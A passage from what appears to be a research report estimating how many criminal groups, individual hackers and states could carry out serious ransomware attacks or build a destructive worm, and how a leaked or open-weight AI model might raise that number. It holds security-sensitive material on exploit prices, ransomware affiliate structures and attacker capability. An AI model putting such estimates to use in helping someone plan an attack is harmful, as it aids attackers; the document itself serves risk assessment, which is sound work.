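Finally, people tend to know others who live near them or do the same work. Doctors everywhere are much more likely than other people to know doctors. This clustering doesn't bias a random sample of the whole population, but it makes the result depend more on luck, since all 12 reports might come from two respondents who work in the same office. It does cause bias when the sample covers the wrong places. Laga and colleagues mention a survey that overestimated how common HIV was in the United States because it interviewed only people in Florida.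 Similarly, a survey of Americans would reveal little about ransomware affiliates living in Russia.

A larger sample can't always solve this. *Error Bounds for the Network Scale-Up Method* (2024) proves that in the worst kinds of network, the error of any scale-up estimator grows with the square root of the network's size, even if everyone answers. A fairly small sample is enough in random networks, but hackers' acquaintances are surely not random, so that result offers limited reassurance.

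### A second survey, of the hidden group

Feehan and Salganik (2014), in *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method*, found a way to correct for these errors without assuming that people mix at random. Whenever someone reports knowing a drug injector, somebody is the subject of that report. The number of reports that people make must therefore equal the number of reports about people, whatever the network looks like. If nobody is reported by mistake, it follows that

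H = (total reports if everyone answered) / (average number of people who would report each hidden member)

In the earlier example, each of the 2,000 respondents represents 25,000 people, so the whole population would make about 300,000 reports. If each hacker had 300 acquaintances who all knew about the hacking, there would be 1,000 hackers, as before. But suppose a second survey, of hackers, finds that they have 150 acquaintances on average and that only a fifth of those know. Each hacker would then account for an average of 30 reports, and the estimate would be 300,000 / 30, or 10,000 hackers.

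The second survey asks members, for instance, how many postal workers they know and how many of those postal workers know that they inject drugs, then scales up the answers. Few members could say directly how many people would report them. Postal workers are a reasonable choice because they are probably about as likely as anyone else to know that an acquaintance injects drugs, whereas drug counsellors would be a bad choice. Maghsoudi, Baneshi and colleagues (2014), in *Network Scale-Up Correction Factors for Population Size Estimation*, carried out this kind of study in Iran. They interviewed 163 men who injected drugs, 76 female sex workers and 600 members of the general public about acquaintances with any of twenty first names.

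Researchers who can't survey the hidden group can divide the basic estimate by three factors instead:

- the share of hidden members' acquaintances who would report them (a fifth in the example);
- the size of hidden members' networks relative to other people's (a half);
- an adjustment for surveys that leave out part of the population, such as children (1 if they leave out nobody).

Here the product is 0.1, so 1,000 again becomes 10,000. But there is no obvious place to get these factors for hackers.

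Feehan and Salganik tested both estimators on simulated populations of 5,000 people, 150 of whom belonged to the hidden group. In one setting, the survey could reach only half the population, and respondents reported only half of their hidden acquaintances. The basic estimate averaged about 50, while the generalised one averaged 150. This confirms the mathematics, but the simulated respondents never wrongly named anyone as a member of the hidden group, and the researchers could draw a proper sample of that group.

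### How well does it work on real people?

The evidence from real populations is mixed. Kadushin (2006) reports a survey of 5,892 people in 14 American communities that estimated heroin use. For groups of known size, the average ratio of true size to estimate was a very good 0.94. But groups with an official count usually have little reason to hide, so this is a weak test of the method for heroin users. The heroin estimates were also higher where respondents thought there was more crime in their neighbourhood, which is encouraging, although the same respondents supplied both figures.

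A harder test was in Curitiba, Brazil. *Assessing Network Scale-up Estimates for Groups Most at Risk of HIV/AIDS* (Salganik, Fazito and Bertoni, 2011) gives five estimates of the number of heavy drug users in the city, made from four data sources. According to *Estimating the Sizes of Populations at High Risk for HIV*, the generalised scale-up estimate was ten times as high as one from the multiplier method, a standard alternative. Nobody knows the true number, so either could be wrong. Respondents might have counted people who weren't heavy users, or the multiplier method might have missed users who weren't in official records.

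Lubbers and colleagues argue that public health researchers have judged network scale-up too harshly, because many of their evaluations used early versions of the method. They may be right in general, but the tenfold gap in Curitiba involved the generalised estimator. The method would probably do no better with professional criminals, who have more to hide.

### Members who recruit members

The generalised estimator requires a sample of the hidden group, and researchers usually get one through respondent-driven sampling. They interview a few members they already know and give each some numbered coupons to pass on to other members. Anyone who brings in a coupon gets an interview and more coupons to pass on. Participants normally receive one payment for the interview and another for each person they recruit. Researchers can trace who recruited whom from the coupon numbers, so nobody has to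 give a name.

Members with many contacts are more likely to receive a coupon, so analysts give their answers less weight. Someone with 20 contacts in the group counts half as much as someone with 10. Feehan and Salganik note that researchers still disagree about how representative these samples are.

A sample like this can show what share of drug users are under 25, for example, but not how many drug users there are. The multiplier method supplies the missing total by scaling up a subgroup of known size. If M is the size of the subgroup and p is its share of the hidden population, then

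H = M / p

If a clinic treated 200 drug users last year and 20% of the sample say they went there, the city has about 1,000 drug users. *One-step estimation of networked population size* (Khan, Lee and colleagues, 2018) lists two assumptions: the sample represents the whole group, and every member is equally likely to appear in the official figure, here the clinic's 200. The second would be unnecessary if the sample were truly random. But people who avoid clinics may well avoid researchers too, which would make the 20% too high and the estimate too low.

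Khan and colleagues also developed a method that needs no official figure. Each respondent describes other members they know by a code based on the last digits of those members' phone numbers. The code records only whether each digit is odd or even and low or high, so a 7 becomes "odd, high". Many numbers share the same code, which protects the people described, but researchers can still estimate how often different respondents describe the same person. They use this overlap to estimate the population's size, as in capture-recapture. In simulations, samples of 250 to 750 people gave reasonable estimates for populations of 5,000 to 40,000.

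### Uses on crime

Nobody seems to have used any of these methods to estimate the number of hackers. The closest study in subject is *A Large-Scale Measurement of Cybercrime Against Individuals* (Breen, Herley and Redmiles, 2022), which surveyed 11,953 Americans and lists network scale-up among its keywords. It measured the experiences of victims, who have much less reason than offenders to keep quiet.

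The 301 network scale-up publications that Lubbers and colleagues reviewed include studies of other covert activities, such as kidney trafficking in Bangladesh, child sexual exploitation material in the Philippines, scientific misconduct, and doping among English athletes. These studies show that people will answer questions about other people's offences. Some young offenders may also talk about their own. In *Understanding cybercriminal behaviour among young people*, Weulen Kranenbarg, Van der Toolen and Weerman (2022) followed a relatively high-risk Dutch sample over time to study cybercriminal behaviour and social networks. Professional criminals would be much harder to recruit.

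### Ransomware affiliates

A survey of the general public would be useless for counting ransomware affiliates. If a country of 50 million had 100 of them and one in ten of their acquaintances knew what they did, a survey of 2,000 people would produce an average of 0.12 correct reports. About nine in ten such surveys would produce no correct reports, and any reports they did produce would probably be mistakes.

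It would make more sense to ask people who do business with affiliates, such as those who sell stolen passwords or launder ransom payments. But they often know only a username, and one affiliate may use several usernames or a team may share one. To scale up the answers, researchers would also need to know how many people work in these trades, and those people are hidden too.

Researchers could run respondent-driven sampling online and pay in cryptocurrency. But affiliates would risk prison if their answers or payments led the police to them, and passing on a coupon could expose their partners too. Some would suspect the researchers were police. The most careful affiliates, who may also be the most skilled, would be the least likely to take part. Anonymous payment would also tempt people to answer several times under different names.

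The multiplier method would need a subgroup of known size, perhaps from records that police had seized. Suppose the records showed that 100 affiliates had worked for one ransomware operator in a year, and 10 of the 40 affiliates in a survey said they had worked for that operator that year. The estimate would be 400 affiliates in total. Even with a perfectly random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 250 to 700. If half of the respondents who had worked for the operator denied it, the estimate would double to 800.

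### Freelance exploit developers

Freelance exploit developers are the most promising of the three targets, because finding software flaws is often legal and developers have professional reputations. A survey could ask security professionals how many people they know who could build a particular kind of exploit within three months. The count would include people who have the ability but have never attacked anyone.

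Suppose a country has 100,000 security professionals, and a survey asks 500 of them, who each know 100 others in the field. If they report 250 capable developers in total, the basic estimate is 100,000 × 250 / 50,000, or 500. If a second survey, of developers, found that only half of their colleagues knew about their skills, the estimate would rise to 1,000. First names would again be a good way to measure how many colleagues each respondent knows. Conference speakers would be a poor choice, because they probably know more exploit developers than most people.

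Respondent-driven sampling might also work, at least among developers who sell to legitimate buyers. For the multiplier method, researchers could count the people software companies publicly credit with finding serious flaws. If there were 150 of them, and they made up 30% of the sample, the estimate would be about 500 developers.

Developers who answered could still break confidentiality agreements or lose sales, since an exploit is worth less once people know it exists. Those who sell to criminals or sanctioned governments could face prosecution and would probably not take part, so both the sample and the estimate would lean towards people who pose little threat. The survey would also miss self-taught developers with no professional contacts. Colleagues are more likely to know how skilled someone is than who buys their work, so the survey would measure capability better than willingness.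 They would also struggle to predict what a less skilled acquaintance could do with a new AI model.

### State units

These methods don't work for state units because the work is secret. An officer who described it to a researcher could go to prison, friends and family may know only a cover story, and colleagues may know little about other units. The generalised estimator divides by the average number of outsiders who would report each officer, which might be close to zero. Using 0.1 instead of 0.3 triples the estimate, and only a survey of the officers could show which figure is right.

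No government would allow such a survey. If a foreign researcher ran one in secret, it would look like espionage, and the coupons would show who works with whom. Any answers could be deliberately false. The survey would also count officers instead of units, and a thousand officers could belong to one unit or to twenty.

With the multiplier method, researchers can at least count organisations rather than people. If the 43 bureaus in the i-Soon indictment were a quarter of all the Chinese security bureaus that use hacking contractors, the total would be 172, and if they were half, it would be 86. But finding the right share would require a representative sample of the bureaus, which secrecy prevents. The recruitment notices and procurement documents that Costello used are a better source because they don't depend on anyone agreeing to answer. Former officials could also guess the number of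 units directly, but that would be an expert survey, since it wouldn't scale up from counts of people they know.

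## How many criminal groups and states are capable today?

The existing estimates come from step-by-step calculations and expert judgement, not from the statistical methods described so far. By these estimates, a few hundred criminal teams could carry out a serious ransomware attack, and between six and two hundred actors could build a worm like NotPetya. Both figures are for attackers with little or no help from AI, so they are a baseline for judging how much a model adds.

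### From 700 affiliates to ten groups

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many criminal groups carry out one kind of ransomware attack. SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, led the work, which used the number of attackers as one input to a model of economic damage.

The scenario involves a group of about ten people with around $1 million in resources, which puts it at OC3. The group, an affiliate of a larger ransomware operator, breaks into companies with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched flaws in internet-facing software. It uses double extortion, stealing a company's data as well as encrypting it, and hopes for an average ransom of about $100,000.

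| Step | Calculation | Groups left | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of eight ransomware operators | 3 × 150 + 5 × 50 | 700 | Guesses, guided by a count of LockBit's affiliates |
| Those that are ten-person groups | About a third of 700, rounded down | 200 | Assumption |
| Those that attack companies of this size | 40% of 200 | 80 | Assumption, guided by data on victims |
| Those that use double extortion | 40% of 80 | 32 | One of several conflicting figures |
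| Those that get in through software flaws | 29% of 32 | 10 | Data on how attacks began |

The starting figure of 700 is uncertain. Murray and colleagues estimate that there are about 80 ransomware operators, but they include affiliates for only eight of them. If each of the other 72 had five affiliates, the total would rise by 360. But the total counts an affiliate twice if it works for two operators.

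No data support the next step, which assumes that a third of affiliates are ten-person groups. The researchers cite a report that more affiliates have been working alone since recent police action, but the report gives no number. Their low and high values for this share, 10% and 50%, would give 70 and 350 groups.

The last three steps use more data, but the data describe attacks, while the calculation needs shares of groups. In one dataset, 39% of victims had revenues of $10 million to $50 million, roughly the size in the scenario. The share of groups that attack such companies could be much higher. If every group chose its victims at random, 92% of groups would hit at least one company of this size in their first five attacks. Data on attack methods have the same problem, because a group might use a stolen password one week and a software flaw the next.

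Estimates of double extortion also vary widely. One source found stolen data in 30% of attacks that involved encryption, while others found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. Murray and colleagues used a figure of about 40% because it was the most directly usable. Using 93% instead would have raised their final estimate from 10 groups to about 22.

Their estimate ranges from 1 to 40. For the low end, they assume that 10% of affiliates are ten-person groups, 25% of those attack companies of this size, and 20% of those use double extortion. For the high end, they use 50%, 50% and 70%. Both ends use a total of 700 affiliates, so the range doesn't include uncertainty about that total. If there were 1,400 affiliates, the range would be 2 to 80. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

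The figure of 10 is also too narrow to be a count of capable groups, because it includes only those that already carry out this kind of attack. A group that normally gets in with stolen passwords could probably learn to use a published software flaw. The second step gives a better estimate of capable groups, about 200, with a range of 70 to 350.

### Checking the figure against LockBit's records

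LockBit was once the most active ransomware operator, and outsiders have seen its internal records twice. In February 2024, police from several countries took over its systems. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, which the British agency published that May, says that investigators identified 194 affiliates. Of these,

- 148 had built an attack, which means generating a copy of the ransomware for a particular victim;
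- 119 had negotiated with at least one victim;
- 80 appear to have received at least one ransom payment.

Murray and colleagues based their figure of 150 affiliates for each of the three largest operators on LockBit's total of 194, which includes people who signed up and did nothing. If other operators' affiliates were like LockBit's, only about 430 of the 700 would ever have negotiated with a victim, and about 290 would have been paid. LockBit's 194 affiliates also joined at different times, so fewer were active at once. By May 2024, after the police operation, the number of active affiliates had fallen to 69.

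A second set of records came out in May 2025, when an intruder broke into the website that LockBit's affiliates used and published its database. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, found 75 user accounts in the data, which cover December 2024 to April 2025. Of these, 54 had built an attack and 35 had negotiated. The 75 include administrators, according to TRM Labs' *LockBit Leak Provides Insight into Ransomware-as-a-Service (RaaS) Enterprise*, so the number of affiliates was somewhat lower.

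The database seems genuine. Gray and colleagues matched 18 ransom payments to Bitcoin transactions, and 29 of the 39 organisations that LockBit named publicly in those months also appear in the records of attacks. But the database may be incomplete, because LockBit's administrator said the leak affected only a minor "lite" version of the site. If so, other affiliates could have been working elsewhere. Having an account was also weak evidence of skill, because LockBit advertised that anyone could sign up in five minutes for $777.

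Neither set of records shows whether a third of affiliates are ten-person groups, as assumed, because an account looks the same whether one person or ten people use it. The records do show that some affiliates were much busier than others. One affiliate, which LockBit claimed to have expelled for attacking a children's hospital in December 2022, in fact stayed and built 127 more attacks. It negotiated with 50 victims, compared with an average of about 18 for affiliates who negotiated at all.

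These figures allow a rough check on the total of 700 using the multiplier method. LockBit's 119 negotiating affiliates dealt with at least 2,110 victims in about 20 months, or roughly 11 a year each. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* counted 2,122 new victims on leak pages in three months, which is about 8,500 a year. Dividing 8,500 by 11 gives nearly 800 negotiating affiliates, while Murray and colleagues' total implies 430.

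The comparison is loose, since leak pages mostly leave out victims who paid, and attackers sometimes list victims who were never attacked or whom someone else attacked. Murray and colleagues also calculated from other LockBit data that the average affiliate had about three victims a year, which would imply about 2,800 affiliates, four times their own figure of 700. That rate is probably too low, because the calculation treats every affiliate as active for four years. Still, both calculations suggest that 700 is more likely to be too low than too high.

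### How many ransomware groups are active?

Security companies count ransomware groups by watching leak pages. The highest recent count is 146 groups in June 2026, from *Threat Actors Surge* by Black Kite, a company that assesses cyber risk. Black Kite counts every group that has named a victim in the past 12 months. Its count was 61 in 2023, 79 in 2024 and 96 in 2025.

Other counts are lower, mainly because they cover a shorter period. Check Point found just over 70 active leak pages in the first quarter of 2026. ITPro's *The number of ransomware groups rockets as new, smaller players emerge* reports that the security company GuidePoint counted 77 groups in the third quarter of 2025. GuidePoint counted 124 over the whole year, according to TechNadu's *Ransomware Attacks Surged 58% in 2025, New Report Finds*. Many groups don't last long enough, or attack often enough, to appear in every quarter.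 Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025) gives 85 groups for the same third quarter, about a tenth more than GuidePoint, although both companies watch the same kind of page.

Much of the recent growth comes from turnover. Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026) reports that 61 new groups appeared between April 2025 and March 2026. Black Kite's total rose by only 31 over roughly the same period, from 96 to 127, so about 30 groups must have stopped naming victims. Some of the new groups are probably old ones under new names, or affiliates who left an operator to work for themselves. GuidePoint counted 57% more groups in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, but the number of victims had been steady at around 1,500 to 1,600 a quarter since late 2024.

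Many of these groups are small. According to Quinn, 47 of the 85 groups in Check Point's count named fewer than ten victims that quarter, which leaves 38 that named ten or more. The five largest groups in Black Kite's data accounted for 43.6% of all victims.

The number of groups can't be used directly as the number of capable teams, because each group is a brand. One brand might be a single person, while LockBit had 194 affiliates. A brand can also disappear from the count while its members carry on. LockBit looked badly weakened in early 2025, but by the first quarter of 2026 it was back in fourth place with 163 victims. The 146 brands are therefore better evidence that there are hundreds of attackers than of the exact number.

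### A survey covering every class of actor

The only estimates here that cover every class from hobbyists to leading states come from a survey that Halstead and Righetti ran for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people, some with expertise in cybersecurity and others who were "superforecasters", people who had scored highly in tournaments for predicting world events. Respondents received about $700 on average.

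Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts took part in the first wave, in July and August 2025, although two of the experts answered only a shorter version. The second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 13 superforecasters but only four experts. Participants considered what attackers could do in three months in the first wave and in 12 months in the second. Everyone received a 16-page version of the report that left out the report's own estimates, so that these wouldn't influence the answers.

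| Class | Estimated number | Chance of being able to make an elite exploit in 12 months: authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1: hobbyist hackers | About 1 million | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TA2: individual professionals | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| TA3: criminal groups and similar organisations | 100–1,000 | 6% | 1% | 25% |
| TA4: lesser cyber states | 10–50 | 33% | 27% | 70% |
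| TA5: leading cyber states | About 5 | 95% | 94% | 95% |

The class sizes are based on the survey, while the percentages are medians from its second wave alongside Halstead and Righetti's own estimates. They say all their figures are best treated as orders of magnitude. The experts surveyed were people who happened to be available, and some had already commented on drafts of the report. They had no chance to discuss their answers with each other, and nobody can check the answers for accuracy because there is no true list of hackers.

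With only four experts, a median can also be misleading. Some gave a TA4 state a 1–5% chance of being able to make an elite exploit, while others put it above 50%. The median of 27% falls between these two groups and may not be close to any expert's estimate.

The estimate of 100 to 1,000 for TA3 fits well with the 200 ten-person groups in Murray and colleagues' calculation, especially since TA3 also includes terrorist organisations and industrial spies. But the sources aren't fully independent. Both use RAND's scale and had to rely on much the same public information about criminals, and Halstead and Righetti thank Omer Nevo, one of Murray's co-authors, for his input.

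### Which states belong on the list?

The survey puts 15 to 55 states in the top two classes. The public reports of attacks that Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues collected for 2014 to 2023 describe attackers from 23 countries, which is within that range. But this is a count of accusations, so it can be too high or too low. A government can be accused after a simple phishing campaign that an OC2 hacker could have run. A skilled and careful government may also escape accusation, as the apparent shortage of Western operations in those reports suggests.

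A military cyber command is even weaker evidence of capability. A government can set one up before it has the staff or tools for a difficult operation, and a state without one can use its intelligence services or contractors. Counting commands would therefore mostly measure how governments organise their armed forces.

Staff numbers are useful only for judging the countries with the largest cyber forces. Halstead and Righetti cite estimates of about 50,000 cyber staff in the US Department of Defense and between 60,000 and 130,000 in China's military. An OC5 operation takes about 1,000 people, so it hardly matters which Chinese figure is right. But an OC4 operation takes about 100, so staff estimates that differ by a factor of two can't settle whether a country that might have 50 suitable people or 150 could carry one out.

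North Korea shows how uncertain the middle of the list is. Its hackers have stolen billions of dollars, and investigators have caught them using zero-day exploits, which rely on flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. But Halstead and Righetti know of no case in which North Korea used an elite exploit of its own. Its WannaCry worm relied on a leaked NSA exploit. North Korea may have been unable to make anything similar, or it may have had its own elite exploits and kept them for spying, since using one in a worm would reveal it to everyone. The American exploits were already public, so North Korea lost nothing by using them.

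### Buying a capability

Some governments buy hacking tools that they couldn't make themselves. How much these purchases add to the number of capable actors depends on what the seller hands over.

Spyware companies such as NSO Group and Intellexa sell governments access to individual phones but keep the exploit code. Halstead and Righetti put the price at $100,000 to $800,000 per infected device. A customer can spy on dozens of people this way, but it can't put the exploit in a worm. Even if the company allowed mass infection, infecting ten million devices at the lowest of these prices would cost $1 trillion. The customer also depends on the company to replace the exploit when the phone's manufacturer fixes the flaw, and the company can end the contract.

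A list of governments that have bought spyware therefore shows which governments are willing to spy with it. If 60 governments that couldn't make an exploit bought spyware from three companies, 60 actors could read a target's messages, but only three could build the tool. Companies also fit awkwardly into a scale of criminals and states. NSO Group has had about 750 employees, and Halstead and Righetti think such companies are plausibly at TA3 or TA4.

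Exploit brokers buy the code itself from whoever wrote it and sell it to governments. An elite exploit typically sells for $1 million to $7 million, which is within the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation. A government that bought one would have what North Korea had in 2017, at least until someone discovered and fixed the flaw. It would then only need to build the rest of the worm, which Halstead and Righetti think almost any TA4 state could do within a year.

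Such a government should count as capable because it could cause the harm within the stated time, even if others wrote some of the code. More states could therefore obtain an elite exploit than could make one. But a purchased exploit may stop working after a single attack, whereas a state with its own developers can make another.

### From class sizes to capable actors

The survey's figures can be used to estimate how many actors could build a data-damaging worm without buying anything. The estimate for each class is its size multiplied by the chance that an actor in it could make an elite exploit, and then by the chance that it could do the remaining work. The paper's own estimates of the second chance are 8% for TA2, 33% for TA3 and 100% for both classes of state. The experts gave lower estimates for TA3 and TA4, with medians of 5% and 55%, while the superforecasters gave 50% and 95%.

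| Class | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TA2 | 1–8 | 0 | 4–35 |
| TA3 | 2–20 | Fewer than 1 | 13–125 |
| TA4 | 3–17 | 1–7 | 7–33 |
| TA5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 11–49 | 6–13 | 27–198 |

These totals are rough, partly because multiplying medians doesn't generally give the median of the product. The zeros for hobbyists also depend on rounding. If one in 100,000 hobbyists could make an elite exploit, that would be ten people, though probably few of them could finish the worm.

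All three columns include about five leading states, and most of the difference between them is in the other actors. Nearly all the capable actors in the experts' column are states, so someone who trusted the experts could concentrate on a short list of governments. Most in the superforecasters' column are criminal groups or individuals, which would mean also worrying about more than a hundred groups and people who might be impossible to identify.

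Halstead and Righetti assume that all actors in a class are equally capable, so 6% for TA3 means a 6% chance that every criminal group could make an elite exploit and a 94% chance that none could. The most likely number of capable groups would then be zero, even though the average is between 6 and 60. It seems more realistic that a few groups are much better than the rest. In that case, 6% is closer to the share of groups that are capable, and there are probably some already.

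### What exploit prices reveal

Prices provide a separate check on how many individual hackers could make an elite exploit. The superforecasters' median of 0.5% amounts to 50 to 500 people in a class of 10,000 to 100,000 professionals. If that many people could make such an exploit, they would have a strong reason to sell it.

Halstead and Righetti estimate what it cost to develop EternalBlue, the NSA exploit behind WannaCry and NotPetya. According to press reports, the work took nearly a year. The number of people involved is unknown, so they calculate the cost for teams of one, three and five. Including salaries and overheads, it ranges from $182,000 to $910,000 in 2012 dollars, or about $250,000 to $1.3 million today. A lone hacker who could develop a similar exploit would spend a year on work worth about $250,000 and then sell the exploit for at least $1 million.

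If thousands of hackers could make that profit, many would try. The supply of exploits would grow, and brokers would no longer need to offer millions. Instead, prices have risen. Crowdfense, one of the brokers, offered at most $3 million for an exploit in 2019 and has since offered up to $7 million. Halstead and Righetti conclude that TA1 and TA2 actors can't make elite exploits.

Demand could explain part of the rise, because more money now depends on software and governments may be willing to pay more. The cost estimate also leaves out failed attempts. If only one attempt in four succeeded, each success would cost a lone hacker about $1 million, leaving little profit at the bottom of the price range. People who could make an exploit might then stay out of the market.

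A more serious problem is that prices depend on how many people sell exploits, not on how many could. Someone with a well-paid job at a technology company may not want to deal with brokers, and an unknown hacker may struggle to get a fair price. Max Smeets, whom Halstead and Righetti cite, argues that buyers often can't test an exploit before paying, since a seller who hands it over for testing has nothing left to sell. Buyers protect themselves by offering less, which drives away some people with good exploits.

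However, hackers who distrust brokers can sell to the software's maker instead. Apple pays up to $1 million for an exploit that takes full control of one of its recent devices without any action by the user, and Google offers $1 million for a similar attack on its Pixel phones. These companies can verify a flaw themselves, so a hacker needs no reputation. If thousands of people had become newly capable of such attacks, they would probably have overwhelmed these schemes by now, and the companies would have had little reason to keep paying so much.

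Records of exploits used in real attacks also suggest that few actors can make elite ones. Halstead and Righetti used an AI model, Opus 4.8, to search a Google database of zero-day exploits that investigators had caught attackers using. In this preliminary analysis, the model found about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025. Their makers were the United States and its allies, spyware companies and one individual, a security researcher known as Orange Tsai. The true number is surely higher, since the NSA used EternalBlue for at least five years before it became public. But criminals who used an elite exploit to make money or cause destruction would struggle to keep it secret for that long.

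Orange Tsai shows that a single person can do this work. He has won some of the best-known hacking competitions, so he isn't typical of TA2, but he doesn't have the staff or budget of a TA3 group. There may be dozens of others like him who work for companies or governments, or who report what they find. Prices and attack records would look about the same with ten such people as with a hundred. The evidence against thousands of capable individuals is therefore strong, but the evidence against dozens is weak. The upper end of the superforecasters' estimate of 50 to 500 looks too high.

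This check doesn't work for states. They make exploits for their own use and rarely sell them, so a new government team could become capable without affecting the price.

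## How would a leaked or open model change the number?

A public copy of a powerful enough model could raise the number of actors able to build a destructive worm from dozens to thousands. That would depend on how much skill its users still needed. The closest precedent is the 2017 leak of the US National Security Agency's exploits, which gave everyone tools that only a few states could have made.

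### The 2017 leak

The Shadow Brokers published the exploits on 14 April 2017. North Korea launched WannaCry on 12 May and Russia launched NotPetya on 27 June. According to Halstead and Righetti, the two worms infected about 900,000 computers. Anyone could have downloaded the same exploits, but no criminal group or lone hacker is known to have used them for a worm on that scale.

Perhaps few people had the other skills a worm requires. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the parts of WannaCry other than the exploit took between 3 and 25 months of one person's work. Its code still contained many errors, and after seven hours a researcher found an accidental kill switch that stopped it from encrypting more computers. Both states also had a head start. An early version of WannaCry existed by February 2017, and the Russian team began work on NotPetya in December 2016 and may have had the exploits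 before they became public.

However, another worm, EternalRocks, appeared only a month after the leak. It used seven of the NSA's tools, compared with WannaCry's two, but it did no deliberate damage, and whoever built it shut it down within weeks, after it attracted press coverage. EternalRocks suggests that the necessary skills weren't confined to the teams behind WannaCry and NotPetya. But it is unclear how many people built it or how skilled they were, so it doesn't prove that a lone hacker could have made a destructive worm.

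Time may have mattered more than skill. After a warning from the NSA, Microsoft released a fix on 14 March, a month before the leak. About 400 million computers had been vulnerable, and many owners were slow to install the fix. Even so, Halstead and Righetti think a worm based on these exploits would have been effective for only about three months after the leak. Their middle estimate for WannaCry is 12 months of one person's work. A lone hacker who started on the day of the leak would therefore have finished far too late, but a ten-person criminal group could have finished in about five weeks.

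Criminal groups may have held back. In 2008 a Ukrainian group infected about ten million computers with a worm called Conficker, then never used it for a major attack because it had drawn so much attention. Fear of the police is a less convincing explanation for lone hackers, since individuals regularly released worms before 2005. Most likely, lone hackers ran out of time, and criminal groups either lacked the skill or didn't want the trouble, though the record isn't enough to tell which.

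A leaked model would remove some of these limits. A software update fixes the flaw an exploit relies on, but people with a capable model could keep looking for new flaws. Halstead and Righetti also point out that a model good enough to develop elite exploits would probably be good at writing the rest of a worm. So if a shortage of time and skills limited attackers in 2017, the precedent understates what a model leak could do. If attackers instead chose to hold back, a leak could add capable actors without adding many attacks. Defenders could use the model too, and Halstead and Righetti consider the net effect on security uncertain.

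### Why a small change in skill matters

Each class of attacker is much larger than the more capable class above it, from about five leading states to about a million hobbyists. If only leading states can do a task, there are about five capable actors. Adding lesser cyber states raises the total to between 15 and 55, adding criminal groups raises it to roughly 100 to 1,000, and adding individual professionals raises it to at least 10,000. One percent of those professionals would be 100 to 1,000 people, about as many as there are criminal groups.

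A leaked or open model could make serious attacks easier, but major computer worms seem to have become harder to produce since the early 2000s. Halstead and Righetti use a dataset by Tom Johansmeyer that contains 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023. Thirteen of them appeared between 1999 and 2004, and many were probably the work of individuals. ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million computers in 2000, took roughly two weeks to write. Software companies then introduced better email filters and regular updates. When Microsoft made updates the default for Windows XP in 2004, the share of users with current software rose from 5% to 90%. Developing a piece of malware took about one month of work on average in 2000 and about ten months in 2018. Hobbyists and lone professionals make up more than 99% of the actors in Halstead and Righetti's figures, and better security seems to have left nearly all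 of them unable to produce a major worm.

The leak of another elite exploit would again make a worm easier to build, because actors would only have to do the rest of the work. Multiplying the estimated chance that actors in each class could do that work within 12 months by the size of the class gives a rough number of capable actors after a public leak.

| Class | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
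|---|---|---|---|
| TA1: hobbyists | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| TA2: individual professionals | 800–8,000 | 0 | 700–7,000 |
| TA3: criminal groups and similar | 33–330 | 5–50 | 50–500 |
| TA4: lesser cyber states | 10–50 | 6–28 | 10–48 |
| TA5: leading cyber states | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | About 11,000–18,000 | 16–83 | About 11,000–18,000 |

Without a leak, the corresponding totals were 11–49, 6–13 and 27–198. All three columns show a large increase, but its size differs between them by a factor of more than a hundred. Most of the gap comes from the estimated chance that a hobbyist could finish the worm, which the authors and superforecasters put at 1% and the experts at 0%. One percent of a million hobbyists is 10,000 people, and nobody can estimate hobbyists' skills precisely enough to tell 1% from 0.1%. The events of 2017 support the lower figures, because if more than 10,000 people could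 have finished a worm within a year, a few of them would probably have managed it within three months.

### If a quarter of professional hackers could do it

A model could do more than a leaked exploit because it could help people make new exploits. In Halstead and Righetti's scenario, an open-weight frontier model without safeguards enables 25% of TA2 actors to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. If there are 10,000 to 100,000 such professionals, that is 2,500 to 25,000 people.

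Halstead and Righetti estimate that only 0.1% of this class could do this without AI, even with 12 months to work. That amounts to 10 to 100 people. A leaked or open model would matter least for the leading states, nearly all of which can already do this, and most for individuals.

Criminal groups would gain as well. A TA3 group has about ten experienced people, each at least as skilled as a typical TA2 hacker. If each had an independent 25% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. People in the same group probably have similar strengths and weaknesses, so the group's chance would be between 25% and 94%. Even the low end is about four times the 6% that Halstead and Righetti estimate without AI.

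The number of people able to build a worm depends heavily on whether the model helps with the whole job or only the hardest part, making the exploit. If it helped only with exploits, and 8% of the newly capable professionals could do the remaining work, 200 to 2,000 more people could build a worm. If it did the remaining work too, the increase could be up to 25,000. Using the experts' median of 0% for the remaining work, better exploits alone would add no individuals.

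The survey's respondents didn't expect the risk to grow nearly as fast as the number of capable actors. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled under the scenario, and expected damage rose two- to fivefold. Risk can grow more slowly than the number of actors because several states could already build such a worm and a single attack can cause most of the damage, so the thousandth capable actor adds much less risk than the tenth.

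The 25% is a threshold chosen for the survey, not a measurement of any model. The median expert expected a model to reach it in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both forecasts came before Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti say the forecasts now look conservative. They didn't think the threshold had been met when they wrote, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards against hacking. But they found it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would meet it.

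### How far behind are open models?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimates that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones. The gap was six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If the same lag applied to exploit development, an open model would match Mythos by mid-2027 at the latest, before the superforecasters' date of 2029.

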